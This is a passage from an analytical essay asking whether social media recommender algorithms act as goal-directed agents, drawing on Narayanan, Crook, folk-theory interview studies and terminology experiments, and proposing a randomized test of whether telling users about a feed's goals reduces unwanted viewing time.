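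Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute supports much of this view. He writes that social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but that their expertise is useful mainly for designing the apps' interfaces. The ranking algorithms mostly search for patterns in records of behaviour and lack common sense.

He also describes platforms as complex systems, whose behaviour can't easily be traced to any one part. Adding a road to a network can slow traffic, but nobody takes this as evidence that the road has goals. American politicians learned to be less civil online because uncivil posts got more attention, so part of what users blame on the algorithm is other people adapting to one another. Small changes can also have large effects. In Narayanan's simulation of how a post spreads, making people 10 percent less likely to see it hardly changed its reach, while making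 them 20 percent less likely cut it tenfold. A dramatic outcome is therefore poor evidence that the algorithm intervened strongly, and even poorer evidence that it had a goal.

Saying that the algorithm wants something can also hide the company's aims. Narayanan thinks Facebook's engineers work on the principle that the algorithm knows best. They use data to determine which posts to amplify, and so avoid taking a position themselves. If the algorithm had desires of its own, they could conveniently blame it. Yet Narayanan calls platforms' reliance on users' quick, unreflective reactions entirely intentional.

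This is hard to fault as a description of a frozen ranker. The best reply accepts it and looks at how the ranker changes between versions. Suppose one version happens to make users more hostile, and wins its A/B test because hostile users return more often. Hostility appears nowhere in the code, the model doesn't represent it, and nobody at the company has to notice it. After several years of such tests, the feed could be very good at making people hostile. Krueger used a simulated news feed to show that an outer loop can have this kind of effect, though with a stronger form of selection than A/B tests. Kenton's team likewise concludes that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

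A sceptic can answer that this moves the goal out of the software. On this view, the company adapts, its goal is the return visits its staff wrote down, and the hostility is a by-product. Natural selection also seems to adapt in the way Kenton's test requires, since it gives animals thicker fur when the climate cools and thinner fur when it warms. Most people wouldn't call natural selection an agent, which suggests either that the test is too broad or that "agent" covers more than they supposed.

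The sceptic is right about where the adapting happens, but "the company wants it" isn't a full explanation either. Narayanan believes that engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms, and anyone who predicted the results of Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula from the company's announced aims would have been wrong. A company does control which measurement it uses to decide whether to keep a new version, and it can fairly be held responsible for that choice even when it didn't foresee the results.

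### What happens when the formula changes

If two people disagree about whether a recommender is an agent but expect the same feed under all conditions, they disagree only about the word "agent". Much of the argument over frozen rankers is like this. A frozen ranker is not an agent by Kenton's test, but it can get the top score on MacDermott's measure. Both results are compatible with the same forecast, that the ranker will keep choosing the post it scores highest and won't adjust if people start responding differently.

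Different claims about where the goal lies lead to different forecasts. Suppose angry posts fill a feed, and the company cuts the weight of replies to zero and changes nothing else.

| Why the angry posts are there | Soon after the change | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| The value formula rewards replies | They become rarer | They are still rare |
| A long-horizon recommender earns reward for time spent, and anger raises it | Little changes | Little has changed |
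| The company keeps versions that bring people back, and anger brings them back | They become rarer | They have returned by another route |
| Users follow and seek out angry accounts | Little changes | Little has changed |

In the third case, a later version might give more weight to the time people spend on a post, and do better in its test because people spend longer on quarrels. Cutting the reply weight would then have reduced quarrels for only a few months. A lasting fix would have to change how the tests are scored.

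The second and fourth cases look alike in this experiment, so telling them apart requires another one, in which the long-horizon recommender is retrained with a different reward. The number of angry posts it recommends should fall if the planner is responsible, but should fall much less if users are seeking them out.

Nikita Bier claims that X sharply cut "ragebait" by changing how it weighted replies. If he is right, that would count against the second and fourth explanations as the main cause on X. It wouldn't decide between the first and the third, since both predict a quick fall in ragebait. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record the same users' feeds before the next change of weights, soon after it, and again after another year of the company's tests.

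## Judging whether people notice the goal and whether missing it harms them

Few users will see records that show a feed's goal, so most have to judge from what appears on the screen. Crook expects them to miss the goal because a feed shows so few of the usual signs of an agent. When a recommender also benefits from people acting against their own interests, it works against users who haven't noticed its goal.

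### From an unfamiliar profile to a harm

Crook scores a recommender on eight properties that researchers in various fields associate with agency. His example is again the video recommender trained by reinforcement learning, so the scores apply better to a long-horizon recommender than to a ranker.

| Property | Recommender's score | Helps people recognize an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: reliably bringing about a particular outcome | High | Yes |
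| Structural coherence: parts that work together | High | No |
| Learning from experience | Fairly high | No |
| Flexibility: adjusting to circumstances | Moderate to high | No |
| Autonomy: acting without a prompt | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Temporal coherence: coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Reflexivity: thinking about its own goals and reasons | Very low | No |
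| Embodiment: having a body in an environment | Very low | Yes |

He offers these scores as rough estimates. The right-hand column draws on psychological research in which people detect agents automatically and usually need several cues at once to do so.

Crook calls pursuing your own goals around another agent "negotiating" its agency. A runner who meets a stray dog can slow down or change her route because the dog has a body, moves by itself and growls. A feed can learn what keeps someone watching without giving any such warning.

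Goal-directedness complicates this argument because it is the recommender's strongest property and also one of the cues people use to recognize an agent. People who could see that a feed reliably gets their attention would have at least one reason to suspect an agent. But a user sees only her own feed and ignores nearly everything it recommends, so the feed fails too often to look as though it is pursuing a goal.

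This matters only if what the recommender optimizes for conflicts with the user's interests. Crook calls a system adversarial towards a person if it behaves as if it were maximizing a score that depends on her acting against her higher-order goals. These are goals she has chosen on reflection and reviews from time to time, such as staying healthy or keeping up a friendship. An action goes against such a goal if a reasonable alternative would have given her a better chance of achieving it. The definition concerns only how the system behaves, so the software needn't represent her goals or intend her any harm.

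The same recommender can therefore be adversarial towards one person and not another. In the earlier example, a user wants to watch five items and watches nine, so four ninths of the viewing that the platform counts goes against her wishes. Another user who wanted to watch nine adds the same amount to the platform's count and gets what he wanted. The definition also depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable alternative. Almost any evening off lowers a student's chance of passing an exam compared with studying, but most students wouldn't consider whatever they did to relax adversarial.

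Crook then gives four conditions under which a system's profile helps to explain a harm:

- Harm: the person suffers because she acted against her higher-order goals while using the system.
- Conflict: the system is adversarial towards her.
- Agency: she would have suffered less, or not at all, if the system had lacked its agent-like abilities.
- Recognition: she would have suffered less, or not at all, if she had recognized the system as an agent.

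He thinks habitual overuse of digital platforms probably meets the first three conditions. Many people say they spend more time on them than they would like, and the platforms' income depends on attention. For the agency condition, he cites Hasan and colleagues, who concluded that recommenders increase excessive viewing on video sites. The experiments that switched algorithmic feeds on and off also offer some support, but they measured use, which isn't always harmful.

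Crook claims that capable software gets people to do things they regret partly because it doesn't look like an agent. This is more original than the claim that software can get people to do such things, which is all he would have shown without the recognition condition.

### Giving the algorithm a character

Plenty of people describe algorithms as though they had personalities. Pedersen (2019) studied YouTube creators for a master's report at Berkeley that shares much of its text with *Agent, Gatekeeper, Drug Dealer*, a paper by Wu, Pedersen and Salehi. The creators pictured the algorithm as one of three people, summarized in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*. The Agent, like a show-business agent, is a friend who finds them work. The Gatekeeper decides whose videos get through and may take a bribe. The Drug Dealer keeps viewers addicted.

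Creators have an unusual reason to think about what the algorithm favours, because their income depends on it. *The Algorithm Is like a Mercurial God*, a conference abstract on YouTube creators, describes them as constantly trying to work out what the algorithm is like and what it favours. It adds that little is known about how these views vary with people's backgrounds or the industry they work in. A viewer who loses an hour to cooking clips may never have thought about what the algorithm favours.

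Listeners can personify a recommender too. For *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues interviewed 30 people in Costa Rica and asked another 22, in focus groups, to draw how Spotify worked. In one common theory, Spotify is a social being that watches its users to recommend music. People called it "my little buddy" or *un muñequito*, a little doll, and drew it with eyes, hands, legs and sometimes a smile. In the other main theory, Spotify is a machine that gives good recommendations if the listener trains it properly. Some people held both theories.

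The researchers chose heavy users for their experience, so casual listeners may have less developed ideas. The drawing task may also have encouraged the faces, since a person is much easier to draw than a weighted sum.

On TikTok, some people go further and treat the feed as fate. De, Cotter and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever needs to see it, will see it*, interviewed 14 creators of what they call algorithmic conspirituality, content that treats the algorithm as mystical or spiritual. They cite recent research that links such interpretations to the unpredictability of algorithms. This complicates Crook's premise because it suggests that people can sense a purpose in a feed even though it has no body or voice. But interviews with 14 creators can't show how many viewers believe this content.

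A German survey better shows how common such beliefs are. The researchers drew five folk theories from interviews with 30 internet users, then tested 19 statements based on them with 331 people, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and education. Four theories were widespread, including one about companies' economic interests. The exception was the theory that algorithms think, which the researchers suggest is based on mistaken ideas about what algorithms can do.

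These findings are compatible with the interviews. A man who draws Spotify with a smile may deny on a questionnaire that it thinks, because people can treat a machine like a person without believing it has a mind. People can also notice software's goal while denying that it thinks. The German respondents could deny this and still believe that their feeds served somebody's profits.

Neither kind of evidence quite tests Crook's premise, because he means an automatic judgement that a person may not be able to report. Someone could say "it's only a program" and still react to a feed as she would to a person, or call it her buddy and react to it as she would to an appliance. The interviews do rule out a simple version of his premise, in which feeds are so unlike agents that nobody ever thinks of them as agents.

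### Whose goal people think it is

The 18 YouTube viewers in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs* were aged 37 to 60 and had university degrees but no technical training. The researchers sorted the viewers' beliefs by whether they thought the viewer, other users, the algorithm or the company influenced the recommendations. One participant imagined the system thinking, "Attention, it is now 9 p.m., the boy is probably off work", which personifies the system but expresses only the belief that YouTube takes the time of day into account. The beliefs in the algorithm category were all about factors of this kind, such as similar videos, similar users, time and place.

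These viewers attributed motives to the company. Three thought that people could pay for a place in the recommendations. Two believed that YouTube employed psychological experts, and one of them said they felt sad that a whole team worked to keep people on the site for profit. This viewer may be wrong about what the psychologists do but is right that YouTube profits from keeping people there, which is a better reason to keep track of time spent on the site than any theory that machines think.

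| Belief | Who has the goal | What the goal is |
|---|---|---|
| The Drug Dealer (YouTube creators) | The software | Keeping viewers addicted |
| The team of psychologists (YouTube viewers) | The company | Profit from people's time |
| The little buddy (Spotify listeners) | The software | Finding music for its friend |
| The machine to train (Spotify listeners) | The listener | Getting the music she wants |
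| The fated video (TikTok creators) | The algorithm, or something beyond it | Reaching whoever needs it |

Only the Drug Dealer and the team of psychologists give users much reason to be on guard. The Spotify listener who thinks of the system as a little buddy has recognized an agent in Crook's sense, or come close to it, and she may trust it more as a result. Similarly, a runner who thinks the stray dog is friendly will stop to stroke it. Recognizing an agent therefore seems too little for Crook's recognition condition, and the user must also see that the system's goal conflicts with hers.

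She might also manage that without thinking of the software as an agent. If believing in a greedy company makes her just as careful as believing in a greedy algorithm, then the harm to her depends on missing the conflict, and the algorithm's unfamiliar profile explains little. Crook could answer that the company is remote, while the feed is what she deals with at midnight. That is plausible, but the interviews don't test it.

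*The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, gives the algorithm all the cues it normally lacks. In its dramatized scenes, Vincent Kartheiser plays three algorithms, one each for engagement, growth and advertising, who watch a teenage boy through his phone from a control room. When he puts the phone down, they discuss how to get him back.

The three men have bodies and voices, act without waiting for him, and remember what worked last time, so a viewer can hardly miss what they are after. But the film may also lead her to believe that her feed understands her loneliness and deliberates about it, whereas X's ranker adds up predicted reactions. In the film's interviews, former technology employees put much of the blame on the business model, but the control room scenes don't show any managers. If the film made people more careful, that would support Crook's idea that cues matter. To find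 out, researchers would have to compare the phone use of people who saw it with that of similar people who didn't, ideally by choosing at random who watches it.

### What a label does to people's caution

For the recognition condition, Crook uses experiments in which researchers changed only how they described a system. He reasons that if perceived agency affects behaviour, people should respond differently to descriptions that suggest different amounts of agency. He cites two papers in which they did, and calls this evidence "merely suggestive". Even that may overstate the evidence, because the results differ in direction.

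Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave each of 397 people one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "technical system", and asked what they associated with it, including whether it had intentions. People thought of "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms, especially "computer", "computer program", "technical system" and "automated system". The choice of term explained 14 percent of the variation in these ratings. But it did not significantly affect whether people thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, including making shopping recommendations.

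Another 622 people read about a system that either assigned a factory worker a machine part to check or evaluated a call centre worker's performance. Readers trusted the system less overall when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model". This looks like the caution that Crook predicts, but something other than perceived agency probably accounts for at least part of the difference. "Automated system" and "computer program" had been among the least humanlike terms, yet people didn't trust them significantly more than "artificial intelligence".

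*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) found that people were more forgiving of a system when its description made it sound more like an agent. In the experiment, 286 people predicted students' grades over 12 rounds with help from a system. Half read that it was an "algorithmic" system, which follows rules, and half that it was an "AI" system, which learns. Both groups got identical forecasts, which were nearly perfect until the sixth round, when the forecast was off by more than 20 percent. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust after the mistake averaged 67 for the AI and 57 for the algorithm.

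Participants thought the algorithmic system was more likely to make the same mistake again, and this lowered their satisfaction with it. A second experiment, with 657 people, used forecasts of share and cryptocurrency prices. Trust after the error was again higher for the AI, at 67 against 63, and the difference remained after adjusting for participants' earlier trust in the system. Participants also read a description of how their system worked, so the name alone may not have caused the difference.

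If this result applies to feeds, a warning label could backfire. A woman who thinks her feed is learning might give it another chance after an evening of quarrels because she expects it to improve, whereas she might close the app if she thought it followed a fixed rule.

Both papers also study trust in a system's competence, which differs from wariness about its goals. A feed can predict extremely well which video will keep someone up until two in the morning, and that person would be wrong to watch it even though the prediction deserves trust. Neither paper tested people with a system that stood to gain from their bad decisions.

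The Facebook users who changed their habits after seeing FeedVis come closer to Crook's case. But they had learned that a filter existed, not what it was for, and they mostly tried to improve their feeds rather than spend less time on them. The study also had no comparison group.

### Seeing too much agency

Other writers worry that people see too much agency in algorithms. The political scientist Kevin Munger makes this case about YouTube in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*. He considers a viewer called Caleb, who had watched videos by Stefan Molyneux, then a popular YouTuber. Munger doubts that any recommender, human or automated, would have kept Caleb from ever coming across one. In his view, the theory that the algorithm mattered because it kept Caleb watching assumes a completely passive person who doesn't leave videos he doesn't want to see.

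He compares this with cable news, whose "recommendation algorithm" just runs one programme after another. The comparison is a good test of Crook's agency condition. If a fixed schedule of the same programmes would have kept Caleb watching just as well, learning and flexibility did no extra harm. Munger's picture of the passive viewer is too stark, though. People who set binding limits on their own screen time are not passive, yet they evidently expect that without those limits they would keep watching when they would rather stop.

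Wojcicki was YouTube's chief executive, and Munger's title suggests why the belief might survive. A company that sells advertising has little reason to deny that its software can influence people. When something goes wrong, the same belief lets its managers talk about the algorithm's behaviour instead of their own decisions. Such beliefs can also harm users. Someone who believes her feed knows everything may not bother with the "Not interested" button, or she may follow a video's advice about her marriage because she thinks the video was meant for her.

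Crook replies that the two worries are compatible. He thinks neither "tool" nor "agent" gives people good intuitions about recommenders, so they can make either mistake, depending on the context. A person might use a feed carelessly because she thinks of it as a tool, but be too impressed by a chatbot that she takes for a person.

This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks that only one of the errors occurs, but it also makes his theory harder to refute. If underestimating and overestimating agency can both do harm, almost any harmful episode will fit one or the other. The theory is testable only if he specifies in advance which error leads to which harm. Underestimation should make people careless, so they watch more than they meant to. Overestimation might make them resigned or credulous, or lead them to blame the wrong party.

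Crook suggests that if clear cues make people more careful, lawmakers could require companies to tell users when they are dealing with a partly agent-like system. But such a notice could confirm the mistake of people who already see their feed as a friend or as fate.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test the recognition condition by showing randomly assigned groups different messages about their own feeds, without changing the ranking software. A phone app could show the message whenever someone opened the feed.

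| Group | What the message tells people |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Something neutral, such as how to change the text size |
| Mechanism | The feed ranks posts by how likely they are to react |
| Company's goal | The company orders the feed to keep them there |
| Software's goal | The feed is trying to keep them there |
| Software's goal, with a character | The same, from an animated figure that moves and returns each day |

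Every morning, participants would say how long they planned to spend on the feed, and the app would record how long they spent. The outcome to compare is unwanted time, meaning the minutes beyond the plan, rather than total time. Suppose a woman plans 20 minutes and watches 45, and the message brings her down to 30. Her unwanted time falls from 25 minutes to 10. If a man plans 20 minutes and would otherwise watch 20, but stops after 10 because of the message, his total also falls, but he loses ten minutes that he wanted.

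The researchers would also have to check that the messages changed what people noticed. Asking "Does your feed have goals?" would suggest the answer. They could instead ask participants to guess quickly what the feed would do in a new situation, such as whether it would show a reminder to take a break. People who see the feed as trying to hold their attention should guess that it wouldn't. Quick guesses are an imperfect measure of automatic judgements, but a better one than a questionnaire about whether algorithms think.

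The experiment would need to run for months, because people soon stop reading a message they see every day. It would also need to be large. If unwanted time varies between people with a standard deviation of 30 minutes a day, reliably detecting a three-minute difference takes about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 8,000 in all.

Crook's account predicts that the message about the software's goal will reduce unwanted time more than the message about the mechanism, and that the animated figure will reduce it further. If the message about the company works as well as either, people need to know about the conflict of interest but don't need to see an agent in the software. If explaining the mechanism is enough, even the word "goal" is unnecessary. And if participants in every group learn to predict what the feed will do but still exceed their planned viewing time by as much as the comparison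 group, failing to notice the goal isn't what keeps them watching.
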